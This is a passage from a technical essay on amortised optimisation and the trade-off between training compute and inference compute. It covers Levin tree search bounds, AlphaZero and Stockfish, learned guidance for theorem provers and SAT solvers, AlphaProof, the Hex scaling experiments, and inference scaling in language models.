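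The method assumes that the records are independent, complete, and drawn from the same conditions as the states the questions are about. Most importantly, it assumes that exceptions are not too rare. If a statement fails once in a million states, 2,000 records have only a 0.2% chance of including an exception, and the program will almost certainly answer yes. A solver with the correct formula would find the exception if it had enough time. If the program learns of an exception after a wrong answer, it can store the exception and avoid repeating the mistake.

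In *Learning to Reason with a Restricted View*, Khardon and Roth relaxed the requirement for complete records. They found that partial records create a trade-off between what a program can learn, how much help it needs from its source of information, and the range of questions it is guaranteed to answer correctly.

### The amortisation gap

A trained model's quick answer is usually somewhat worse than the best one available. The *amortisation gap* is this loss in quality. Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, define it for policies as the difference between the two sides of

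J(learned policy) ≤ J(best policy of the same form)

where J measures how well a policy does and the best policy comes from optimising each situation directly. In the straight-line example, the best answer has a cost of zero and the model's answers cost 1/180 on average, so the gap is about 0.006. More training data would not reduce it, because a straight line cannot follow a curve. A more flexible model would.

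A few steps of ordinary optimisation can narrow the gap by improving the model's answer. For x = 0.5, the line predicts 0.333. Moving the answer against the slope of the cost, with a step size of 1/4, gives 0.292, which halves the distance to the best answer of 0.25. Marino and colleagues trained a network to make such corrections, using the slope as an input. It outperformed direct policies on simulated robots and could adapt to a changed cost function, which a direct policy cannot do without retraining. But each correction takes more computation, and the more powerful optimiser was also more likely to favour answers that scored well only because of errors in the estimated cost. In the direct policies that Marino and colleagues examined, the gap had only a minor effect on final performance. It did more harm during training, when it kept the policy from trying some of the better actions.

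How much stored work could replace these later steps? Pan, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *Memory–Computation Tradeoffs in Semi Amortized Parametric Optimization*, analysed a program that stores solved problems, looks up the nearest one and improves its solution with K steps of optimisation. For a well-behaved class of problems, the number of stored solutions it needs is at most proportional to

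(ρᴷ / ε)ᵈ

where ε is the permitted error, d is the number of quantities that distinguish one problem from another, and ρ is a number below 1 that reflects how fast the optimiser converges. With ten such quantities, halving the permitted error multiplies this limit by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Their lower limit grows 32-fold. Each extra step of optimisation reduces the memory needed, and for another class of problems there is a number of steps beyond which more memory brings no benefit at all.

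These results apply to looking up the nearest stored solution. A neural network that finds a pattern in the solutions can need far less memory, just as the straight line needs only two parameters. But the results show how much memory amortisation needs when a program can rely only on similarity.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Training minimises the average error over the training inputs, so it does not guarantee accurate answers for other inputs. At x = 2, well outside the training range of 0 to 1, the line predicts 1.83, while the best answer is 4. This error is 26 times as large as the error at x = 0.5.

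People may make similar errors. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *A theory of learning to infer*, argue that people learn to judge probabilities from the kinds of questions they usually meet. By changing the mix of questions in an experiment, they could control whether people gave too little weight to new evidence or to what they already knew.

Amortisation is riskier when a mistake is dangerous. In *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition*, Li, Toussaint and colleagues (2026) trained a network to choose which measurement an engineer should take next without pushing a machine into an unsafe state. The conventional method refits a statistical model after each measurement, which takes computation that grows with the cube of the amount of data, and then searches for the most informative measurement that appears safe. The network replaces both steps with one quick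 calculation. It learned only from simulated functions, so its safety depends on how closely the real machine resembles them. The conventional method also relies on assumptions about the machine, but it checks a safety constraint before each choice.

If a program can check answers cheaply, it can send the failures to a slower solver, as Amos suggests. This changes the break-even point. Suppose a fraction p of the model's answers fail the check. The average cost per query is then m + ps, and the break-even point becomes

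n = C / ((1 − p)s − m)

With the earlier figures, a failure rate of 20% raises the break-even point from about 10,010 queries to about 12,500, and a rate of 90% raises it to about 101,000. Above 99.9%, training never saves as much computation as it uses. A model that is wrong most of the time can still save computation, as long as checking its answers takes little computation and catches its mistakes. A program can quickly check a proposed satisfying assignment for a SAT formula, but it has no comparably quick check for a prediction that no such assignment exists.

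### The limit of unlimited training

Amos warns that amortised optimisation does not "magically" solve intractable problems. In most of its successes, an ordinary solver could already solve a single problem reasonably well, and the difficulty was solving so many of them.

To do all the hard work of an NP-complete problem during training, a network would have to compress the answers enormously. A program could, in principle, solve every possible formula in advance and store the answers in a table. But with only 20 variables there are 9,120 possible 3-SAT clauses and therefore 2⁹¹²⁰ possible formulas, so the table would need more than 10²⁷⁰⁰ entries.

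The assumption that P ≠ NP does not by itself rule this out. It concerns a single algorithm that works for formulas of every size, while training could produce a different network for each size and take as long as necessary to find its weights. Complexity theorists study this possibility using the class *P/poly*, or non-uniform P. It contains the problems that can be solved with one circuit for each input size, where circuit size grows only polynomially. A neural network with fixed weights and limited numerical precision counts as such a circuit, even if it writes out a polynomial number of steps before answering.

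Kautz and Selman point out that P/poly is large enough to include some problems that no program can solve, because each circuit can have the answer for its own input size built in. But Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that if P/poly contained SAT, the *polynomial hierarchy* would collapse to its second level.

The hierarchy classifies statements by how often they alternate between "there is" and "for every". SAT involves only "there is". A statement about a game might be that there is a move such that, for every reply, there is another move that wins. Most complexity theorists believe that each further alternation allows harder problems. If the hierarchy collapsed to its second level, problems with any fixed number of alternations would be no harder than problems at that level.

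The proof starts with a statement of the form "for every x there is a y that passes a quick test". If small networks for SAT exist, one can find y bit by bit, by answering whether a solution exists with the first bit set to true, then doing the same for the second bit, and so on. The original statement is therefore equivalent to "there is a network such that, for every x, the y it finds passes the test". The test rejects any wrong y, so the new statement doesn't need to assume that the network is correct. This swap puts "there is" before "for every", and it also reduces longer chains of alternating "for every" and "there is" to two.

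Karp and Lipton's theorem thus makes it unlikely that polynomial-size networks could solve every SAT formula, however long they were trained. Nobody has proved that they cannot, and such a proof would also show that P does not equal NP, since every problem in P is in P/poly. Kautz and Selman showed that knowledge compilation has a similar limit. Unless P/poly contains all of NP, no compact data structure can always answer questions about the best Horn upper bound in polynomial time, even after unlimited preprocessing.

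The theorem, like the assumption that P ≠ NP, limits only networks that answer correctly on every formula. It does not determine how well a network could do on the formulas people use in practice.

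## How a learned policy shortens a search

A learned model called a policy can guide a search by giving each possible next step a probability. The program tries the likely steps first and still reaches the others if those fail. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so a three-step solution whose steps have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.2.

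Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, proved how the length of a search depends on this probability. Their algorithm, Levin tree search, gives every position a cost of

d / π

where d is the number of steps from the start and π is the probability of the path. The algorithm always *expands* the position with the lowest cost, which means generating the positions one step further on. It expands at most about d/π positions before it finds a solution, where d and π belong to the solution with the lowest cost.

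### Where the bound comes from

Suppose a policy gives two first steps probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the program always expands the step with the lowest ratio of depth to probability. The ratios are 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7 and 1/0.4 = 2.5, so the program expands the first one. If the policy then splits its probability evenly between two further steps, each has a ratio of 2/0.3 ≈ 6.7, so the program tries the other first step before going deeper. A depth-first search would search everything below its first choice before trying the alternative.

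A search that always chooses the most probable position may never reach the solution. Suppose the start has two branches, each with probability 0.5. One is an endless corridor with only one possible step at each point, so every position in it keeps probability 0.5. The other splits into two positions with probability 0.25 each, and one of these is the solution. The search would follow the corridor forever. Levin tree search instead chooses the position with the lowest ratio of depth to probability. This ratio is 2/0.25 = 8 for the solution and 2k for the position k steps along the corridor, so the program follows the corridor for about four steps before it finds the solution.

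To prove the bound, suppose the program reaches a solution whose depth divided by its probability is c. No position it has expanded has a higher ratio, so the depth of each is at most c times its probability. A branch of depth d passes through only d positions, so the number of expanded positions is at most the sum of the depths of the branch ends. The branch ends are mutually exclusive outcomes, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and their depths add up to at most c. The program has therefore expanded at most c positions.

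The bound is also fairly tight. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) gives a lower bound that differs from it only by a factor depending on the number of available actions and the average depth of the search tree. A developer can therefore train a policy to minimise the bound directly.

The idea is older than learned policies. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a *universal search* for problems whose answers a program can check. It runs all possible programs in parallel and gives each a share of the time equal to its prior probability, p. A program that needs t steps then finishes when the total reaches t/p. If p is 1/1,000 and t is 50, the search takes 50,000 steps. Ray Solomonoff developed this ratio of running time to prior probability in the 1980s, and Orseau and colleagues adapted his theorem by replacing running time with depth and the prior with a policy.

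Levin's prior halves a program's probability with each extra bit of length, so searching for a 100-bit program can take about 10³⁰ times as long as running it. This factor does not grow with the size of the problem, but it makes the search too slow to be practical without a better prior.

### A search twenty steps deep

If a problem's only solution is 20 steps long and each step has ten choices, a uniform policy gives every choice a probability of 0.1. The bound is then 20 × 10²⁰, or 2 × 10²¹ expansions. A policy that gives each correct step a probability of 0.5 reduces this to about 21 million. At 0.9, the bound is 20/0.9²⁰, or about 165. The table shows the bound at other depths.

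| Depth | Uniform (0.1) | 0.5 per step | 0.9 per step | 0.99 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10¹¹ | 10,240 | 29 | 11 |
| 20 | 2 × 10²¹ | 2.1 × 10⁷ | 165 | 24 |
| 40 | 4 × 10⁴¹ | 4.4 × 10¹³ | 2,706 | 60 |
| 80 | 8 × 10⁸¹ | 9.7 × 10²⁵ | about 366,000 | 179 |

At any fixed accuracy below 1, the bound still grows exponentially with the depth d. The policy replaces the branching factor of 10 with a smaller number, which is 2 at an accuracy of 0.5 and about 1.11 at 0.9. To avoid exponential growth, the policy has to become more accurate as solutions get longer. If its average error per step is 1/d, the whole path has a probability of about 0.37, and the bound is about 2.7d.

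Intermediate goals can also shorten a search. If the program could detect the halfway point, a policy with accuracy 0.5 would need two searches of depth 10, with at most 20,480 expansions in total instead of 21 million. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) develops a version of the algorithm that can start new searches from intermediate positions.

A single bad prediction can greatly increase the bound for an otherwise good policy. If 19 of the 20 steps have probability 0.9 and the other has probability one in a million, the bound rises from 165 to about 148 million. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest mixing the policy with a uniform one. If 1% of the probability at each step is spread evenly over the ten choices, the bound for this problem falls to about 175,000. When every step has probability 0.9, this mixing raises the bound only from 165 to 197.

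### A test on Sokoban

Orseau and colleagues tested Levin tree search on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their network solved about 65% of the levels when it played each one once without searching. With Levin tree search, it solved all 1,000 using 6.6 million expansions. Adding 1% uniform noise reduced this to 5.0 million. A search with a uniform policy solved only 88 levels within its limit of 100,000 expansions per level.

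But LAMA, a conventional planner with a hand-designed heuristic, also solved every level, with only 3.2 million expansions. The learned policy needed fewer expansions on most levels but far more on a few. Its training had taken 3.5 billion steps, about 1,100 times the number of expansions LAMA needed for the whole test. These counts also leave out the time per expansion, which is generally longer with a neural network.

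The bound depends on one solution path, so it can be a poor guide when there are many solutions. If half of all sequences of 20 two-way choices lead to a solution, a program that samples whole sequences at random needs about two attempts. If all the solutions are at depth 20, Levin tree search with a uniform policy would expand about a million positions before finding one.

### The cost of consulting the policy

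Suppose one call to the policy takes as much computation as 100,000 plain expansions. With ten choices per step, an unguided search to depth d needs at most d × 10ᵈ expansions. At an accuracy of 0.5, a guided search needs at most d × 2ᵈ expansions, each with one call. By these bounds, guidance saves computation only if 5ᵈ is greater than 100,000, which first happens at depth 8 (5⁷ is 78,125 and 5⁸ is 390,625).

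A policy that needs much more computation raises the depth at which guidance starts to save operations by surprisingly little. A language model with 10 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations to write one token. If a plain expansion takes 1,000 operations, one token takes as many operations as 20 million expansions, but guidance at 0.5 still reduces the total from depth 11 onward. This is because the operations per call multiply the total by a constant, while the saving grows exponentially with depth.

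The computation each call takes matters more when a developer has to choose between two policies. At depth 20, a policy with accuracy 0.9 that takes as much computation per call as 100,000 expansions needs up to the equivalent of about 16 million expansions for the whole search. A policy with accuracy 0.5 that takes almost no computation per call needs up to about 21 million. A small, fast model can therefore be nearly as efficient as a much more accurate one.

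Programs that search over a language model's written steps often make extra calls to score each step. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, avoided these extra calls by using Levin tree search with the probabilities the model had already calculated while writing. They tested four models on block-stacking, logic and sorting problems with a fixed number of calls, and Levin tree search was about as accurate as the other search methods or more accurate. Their version of the bound guarantees less because it covers only the steps the model wrote, and the search stops at the first complete answer, which may be wrong.

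Developers can also use a compute-intensive model once and keep the result as ordinary code. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, had language models write search rules in C++, along with game-specific rules of thumb for choosing moves. They compared the search rules with 15 established versions of tree search in more than 400 game environments under a controlled compute budget, and the new rules were consistently among the best.

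### AlphaZero and Stockfish

Chess programs have balanced good guidance against fast search in very different ways. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second. Stockfish, a chess program that then used handwritten rules to score positions, examined 70 million, about 875 times as many.

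AlphaZero's network produces a policy and also estimates the result of the game from the current position. The program uses them in *Monte Carlo tree search*, which repeatedly follows a path from the current position, evaluates a new position at the end and updates the averages along the path. One common formula, given by Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, selects the move with the highest value of

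Q + 1.5 × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result found for the move so far, P is its probability under the policy, N is the number of visits to the position and n is the number of visits to the move. Suppose a position has had 100 visits. A move with Q = 0.10, P = 0.6 and 60 visits scores about 0.25. A move with Q = 0.05, P = 0.1 and only 4 visits scores 0.35, so the program examines the less likely move next.

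After the search, training adjusts the policy to match the share of visits that each move received. A better policy makes the next search more selective, and that search provides better training data. Like the amortised methods described earlier, this training reuses the results of search, but here the program generates its own solved examples.

AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. Each program had one minute per move, but the match did not compare equal amounts of computation because AlphaZero used four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while Stockfish used 64 processor threads. AlphaZero's training had used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 64 more to adjust the network. It overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training.

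In Go, AlphaZero examined only about 16,000 positions a second. After eight hours of training, it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It later won 60 of 100 games against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier self-taught program that had trained for three days. Go has far more legal moves per turn than chess, and nobody had found handwritten scoring rules for it that worked nearly as well as those for chess.

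Braun's results show how much of such a program's strength comes from search. He trained a network with 6.3 million parameters for two and a half days on eight graphics processors. Its strength is measured on the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%.

| Searches per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
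| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

The first 100 searches added about 800 points, while the last tenfold increase added 137. Experiments with the board game Hex have measured the extent to which more training can make up for less search.

Stockfish's developers chose a much smaller network, added in August 2020, that scores positions and leaves the choice of moves to the existing search. A typical chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update most of the previous calculation instead of repeating it. Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version examined more than 50 million positions a second, half as many as before. Its better scoring more than made up for the lost speed, and it was about 90 Elo points stronger at equal clock time, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*.

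The developers later removed all the handwritten scoring rules in Stockfish 16.1. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 can examine more than 500 million positions a second. The network in Stockfish 19 learned from hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Stockfish, the strongest chess program, uses a large network to prepare training data and a small one during the game.

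### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play chess without searching. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken a single processor 8,864 days. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the scores.

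The program runs the network on every legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted score. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. Memorisation cannot explain this, because most games soon reach positions that were not in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament among chess programs, with ratings on a separate scale.

| Program | Best rating without search | Rating with search |
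|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | 2,299 | not tested |
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | not tested | 2,711 |

Searching with only 400 simulations per move raised AlphaZero and Leela by more than 400 rating points each. A transformer trained on data from one version of Stockfish remained about 400 points below that version.

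The network also had some practical weaknesses. It received only the current position, so it could not detect when a move would repeat an earlier position and allow a draw. When several moves were winning, it could switch between plans without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues addressed this by using Stockfish to choose among the best moves when they all appeared to be winning, so the program was not completely free of search. A chess master who reviewed its games also found occasional tactical mistakes.

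The transformer's developers call it impractically slow, and it was not designed to save computation. Stockfish took about 1.5 seconds on average to score each training position. If each move the transformer chose replaced a Stockfish search of that length, it would have to choose more than 530 million moves to offset the computation used for scoring alone. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, describes more specialised networks of similar size that play better than Ruoss and colleagues' transformer with fewer operations.

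### Theorem provers and SAT solvers

A theorem prover can use a learned model before the search, to choose facts from a library, or during it, to choose the next clause. Choosing facts takes only a few calls to the model per problem, so the model can be fairly large. If it reduces 10,000 facts to 100, the number of ways to choose five of them falls from about 8 × 10¹⁷ to 75 million. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025) presents LeanHammer, which combines such a model with conventional provers and is the first general-purpose hammer for the proof assistant Lean. It performed well on Lean's main library and on problems from outside it.

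Choosing clauses requires a model that uses much less compute, because Vampire has to score so many of them. Suda therefore runs the most compute-intensive part of his network only once, on the original problem. This gives every symbol and starting clause a list of numbers, and two small networks combine these lists as new clauses appear. One follows a clause's derivation and the other its structure. They generalise the usual preferences for old clauses and short ones. On problems not used in training, Vampire solved 20% more with this guidance.

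*Teaching Vampire New Tricks* (Chvalovský, Suda and Urban, 2026) extended the test to problems from three proof assistants. Each run had a limit of 32 billion processor instructions, or about 12 seconds. The network's calculations also count toward this limit, so the comparison is close to one at equal time.

| Problems | Default strategy | With learned guidance | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mizar, 5,000 unseen | 1,543 | 3,101 | 101% |
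| Isabelle, 5,000 unseen | 2,178 | 2,715 | 25% |
| Coq, 5,000 unseen | 399 | 772 | 93% |
| TPTP, 15,500 also used in training | 8,511 | 10,864 | 28% |

The network has only about 250,000 parameters, but training it on the TPTP problems took a day and a half on a server with 128 processor cores. That is roughly enough computation for a million 12-second proof attempts.

Guidance from a network trained on one collection also usually made Vampire perform worse on the others than it did with its default strategy. Chvalovský and colleagues suspect that the networks mainly learned to handle each collection's way of encoding problems, rather than how to control a prover in general. A single network trained on all four collections for 17 days almost matched the separate networks.

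The gains are smaller when the prover already has many strategies. Chvalovský and colleagues spent 20 days searching for good combinations of strategies. Adding guided strategies to the collection increased the number of problems solved by 4.1% overall, and by 12.2% with a time limit of about 10 seconds. Other conventional strategies can evidently solve some of the problems that learned guidance solves.

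Modern SAT solvers leave even less time to run a model, since they make guesses very quickly and adjust how they choose them after each conflict. Eriksson, Poesia and colleagues (2026) trained a network to suggest an order for the variables before the solver starts, in *Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers*. This produced significant speedups on random formulas and on artificial ones that resemble industrial formulas, including some much larger than those in training. It did not speed up the solver on formulas with very many variables or on the harder industrial ones. Eriksson and colleagues think this is partly because the solver quickly replaces the suggested order with its own. Clause learning already works well on these formulas, so a learned policy has to improve on a much stronger method than plain backtracking.

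### AlphaProof

*What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof in Lean as a sequence of *tactics*, commands that each change the list of remaining goals until none is left. A tactic can include any formula, so the number of possible next steps is unlimited. No policy can give them all the same probability, and a language model has to propose steps as well as rank them.

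AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that Thomas Hubert and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, combines such a model with a tree search like AlphaZero's. Its network, which has about 3 billion parameters, reads the current goals, proposes tactics and estimates how many more are needed. Lean carries out each tactic and rejects invalid ones. Some tactics split a goal into several subgoals, so the search tree has to distinguish alternative tactics, only one of which has to work, from subgoals, which must all be proved.

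The network first learned from general text, code and existing Lean proofs. A language model then translated about a million mathematics problems into about 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, and each success became training data. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, the equivalent of 4,000 TPUs running for 20 days.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trained further after it received the problem. A language model generated many variations, such as special cases and simpler versions, and AlphaProof trained on these while still attempting the original. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, and took up to three days on a problem.

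Training a policy for a single query can be worthwhile when the ordinary search would take far longer than the training, even though the usual break-even calculation relies on spreading the training over many queries. For a proof of 40 steps, raising the accuracy of each step from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the bound from 44 trillion expansions to about 2,700, which could justify a large amount of training.

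The probability that a language model finds a proof can depend heavily on how the theorem is worded. Olejniczak and colleagues tested models that write a whole proof at once and found that small changes, such as reordering the parts of a statement, could take a model from nearly always proving a theorem to almost never proving it. Spreading the same number of attempts over several equivalent wordings made success more reliable and produced more proofs.

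### How much past data can help

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) ask how far experience can in principle speed up a search when a program can check any proposed answer. They measure a policy by the number of bits it needs to describe the solution path, which is −log₂ π. In the 20-step example, the uniform policy needs 66.4 bits and the policy with accuracy 0.5 needs 20, so the second policy's bound is smaller by a factor of 2^46.4, or about 10¹⁴. In general, training data that shortens the description of a solution by k bits speeds up the search by a factor of 2ᵏ.

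The information that the solution shares with the data therefore limits how much a learned policy can shorten the search. A hint also shortens a search by providing information about the solution. Ten useful bits make the search about 1,000 times faster, and a complete plan removes the need to search. But if someone sets a combination lock at random, studying the combinations of a million other locks cannot help, because they share no information with the answer.

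Achille and Soatto also derived a limit on how much learning from examples can speed up a search. Suppose a single process generates all the problems, and its shortest complete description is 30 bits long. Independent examples can reveal only what that process is, so any number of them can speed up an ideal search by a factor of at most about 2³⁰, or a billion. Experience therefore helps most when the world that produces the problems is complicated but keeps reusing the same facts. In a very simple world, an ideal search without training would already find the pattern fairly quickly.

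Human writing seems to keep supplying new reusable information. In studies that Achille and Soatto cite, the information shared between two long stretches of text of n tokens each grows roughly as n^0.8. If solutions behave similarly, the logarithm of the speedup from n tokens of training data is about

T^0.8 − 0.8 × T / n^0.2

where T is the length of the solution in tokens. The first term is the limit with unlimited data and the second is the shortfall. For a solution of 10,000 tokens, 100,000 training tokens give about half of the limit, and 10 trillion give about 99%. The formula leaves out constant factors, so it describes how the speedup grows and cannot predict its size.

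Achille and Soatto acknowledge that real models need much more data, partly because a fact has to appear several times before a model can identify it as useful. The formula also assumes that new problems come from the same source as the training data, which was not true when Vampire's guidance was moved from one collection to another. It covers only the speedup in the search, not the computation needed to extract the information from the data.

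## Trading training compute against inference compute

A game-playing program can become stronger if its network trains for longer or if it searches more before each move. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gave the first clean measurement of how much of one can replace a given amount of the other.

### The Hex experiments

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are the same on a board of any size, so a researcher can make the problem harder by enlarging the board. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, which gives a fixed standard for measuring other programs.

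Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single node to eight layers of 1,024 nodes. Jones saved about 2,800 versions from different stages of training, rated them by playing them against one another, and set perfect play at zero on the Elo scale. The best versions won as many games against MoHex as they lost.

On every board, a network needed a minimum amount of training before it did better than random play. Its best possible rating then rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, until it reached perfect play. In this range, a program with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three.

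Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the training compute needed for perfect play by seven. The six increases from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 therefore multiplied it by about 118,000. Training to near-perfect play on the 9 × 9 board still took less than three hours on one graphics processor, but if the same growth continued up to 19 × 19, training on that processor would take more than 90,000 years.

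Training exploited a great deal of regularity in the game. Compute grew far more slowly than the number of ways to mark each cell as empty, black or white, which rises from about 20,000 on the smallest board to 4 × 10³⁸ on the largest. Compute grew exponentially with the number of rows, but a board with n rows has n² cells, so it grew slower than exponentially with the number of cells.

On the 9 × 9 board, Jones also varied the number of positions searched per move at test time, from 1 to 512. A tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a fifteenfold reduction in test-time compute at the same rating, until the search was down to one position and could not shrink further. Jones was surprised that the two substitute so easily, and suggested that a search has to improve only the current decision, while training has to improve decisions across all the positions a program may meet.

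At this rate, training seven times as much has about the same effect as searching ten times as much per move, so a developer who adds a row to the board could do either and leave the other unchanged. Either way, the required compute grows exponentially with the number of rows, although training is done in advance and can serve many games.

### The best split for N queries

Suppose the exchange rate from Hex holds for some task, and a developer expects N queries. If training compute C rises tenfold, the compute per query falls fifteenfold. Since 15 is about 10^1.18, the compute per query is k / C^1.18 for some constant k, and the total is

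C + N × k / C^1.18

Increasing C by 1% raises the first term, training compute, by 1% and lowers the second, total inference compute, by about 1.18%. This saves compute as long as training compute is less than 1.18 times inference compute. The total is therefore lowest when training compute is 1.18 times inference compute, or about 54% of the total.

The table gives an example with a million queries, where a million units of training would leave each query costing 100 units.

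| Training (millions of units) | Units per query | All queries (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 101 |
| 3 | 27 | 27 | 30 |
| 8.9 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 16.5 |
| 30 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 32 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 100.4 |

The break-even formula shows whether a fixed amount of training is worthwhile, while this calculation gives the best amount. That amount grows roughly as N^0.46, where N is the number of queries. With 100 times as many queries, the best amount of training is about 8 times as large, and the average compute per query, including training, falls about twelvefold.

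The rule fails when there are very few queries. For a single query in the same example, the formula gives about 16,000 units of training and 13,000 units of inference. A network with so little training might not do better than chance, and the exchange rate would then no longer apply. A developer with so few queries would normally use an existing model or an ordinary solver.

It also fails when every query needs a minimum amount of inference compute. If that minimum is 20 units, training beyond 3.9 million units does not reduce inference compute any further. The best plan then uses 20 million units for inference, about five times as much as for training, so high inference compute alone does not show that a developer has trained too little.

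The best split depends on the exchange rate. If ten times more training compute reduces the inference compute needed by a factor of 10ᵃ, then by the same argument the best ratio of training to inference compute is a. For example, if ten times more training compute reduces inference compute only threefold, a is 0.48, and the developer should use about half as much compute for training as for inference.

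### How language models spend inference compute

A language model can use more inference compute by writing a longer chain of thought. Accuracy often rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, then levels off. OpenAI's launch charts for o1, its first reasoning model, showed this in 2024. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's reading of the charts, in which 100 times more inference compute raised the model's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition from around 20% to around 80%. That is about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase, a rate that cannot continue for long because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

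*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares benchmark scores with token use for models from successive half-years and finds diminishing returns from additional tokens in every period. In most periods, the model that used the most tokens did not have the highest score. The number of tokens used by the highest-scoring model has generally grown over time, so newer models can make use of longer reasoning.

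Repeated sampling spends the compute on separate attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.1, the chance of at least one success is 65% after ten attempts and 99% after 44. The share of problems solved on a whole benchmark rises more slowly, because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose p is 0.1 for half the problems and 0.001 for the other half. A hundred attempts solve nearly all of the easier half but only 10% of the harder half, about 55% in total. Putting the average p into the formula would wrongly predict 99%.

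The formula also assumes that a checker can identify the correct attempt. Without one, a developer can take the most common answer, but it may be wrong. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, taking more samples makes it more likely that the wrong answer will be the most common.

Extra samples can also add little because they resemble earlier ones. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a system for grid puzzles that first explores possible rules in parallel and then writes a precise solution. The paper reports that further samples in the writing stage seemed to have diminishing returns, and that more varied explorations were a better use of compute.

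Tree search also has diminishing returns. In the Hex experiments, each network's rating followed an S-shaped curve as its search grew, and the gains of Braun's chess program flattened similarly.

A model can also revise its answer after feedback, such as an error message from a program it has written. The benefit depends mainly on whether the feedback contains new information. A failed test can show where a fault is, but an instruction to check the answer again adds no information. The computation can grow faster than the number of revisions because the model has to process all the earlier text each time. If each round adds 2,000 tokens and the model rereads the whole text, it reads 420,000 tokens over 20 rounds and about 10 million over 100. Providers reduce this computation by storing earlier calculations in a cache. OpenAI gives a 90% discount for reading cached text, according to OODA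 Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*.

Training and inference are no longer separate when a model changes its own weights after receiving a query, as AlphaProof did on its hardest problems. In *Agentic-TTT*, Lu and Kankanhalli (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model several methods for such *test-time training*. Always using one of them raised its accuracy on questions about a passage from 4% to 47% but lowered its accuracy in mathematics from 53% to 16%. A learned policy that chose when to train, and with which method, raised overall accuracy from 26% to 51%. The policy could also store the resulting skills and reuse them for later queries. The size of the accuracy gain is specific to this benchmark, because Lu and Kankanhalli selected mostly queries that could benefit from test-time training.

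### How far inference replaces model size

In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues compared a small language model with one about 14 times as large on competition mathematics, giving the small model enough extra inference to equalise the total compute. The small model often did better on problems it could already solve some of the time. On the hardest problems, extra inference helped very little and the larger model did better. The small model's advantage also shrank when the expected number of queries was large compared with the amount of training, as the calculation for N queries suggests.

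*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that small models can outperform larger ones with well-allocated inference, but that the gain depends on the task and on the method of search or verification. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) derives a similar result for a simple statistical model that draws several candidate answers and chooses among them with a scoring function. In this model, extra inference helps more than extra training when the scoring function is good and the task is easy enough, but its advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

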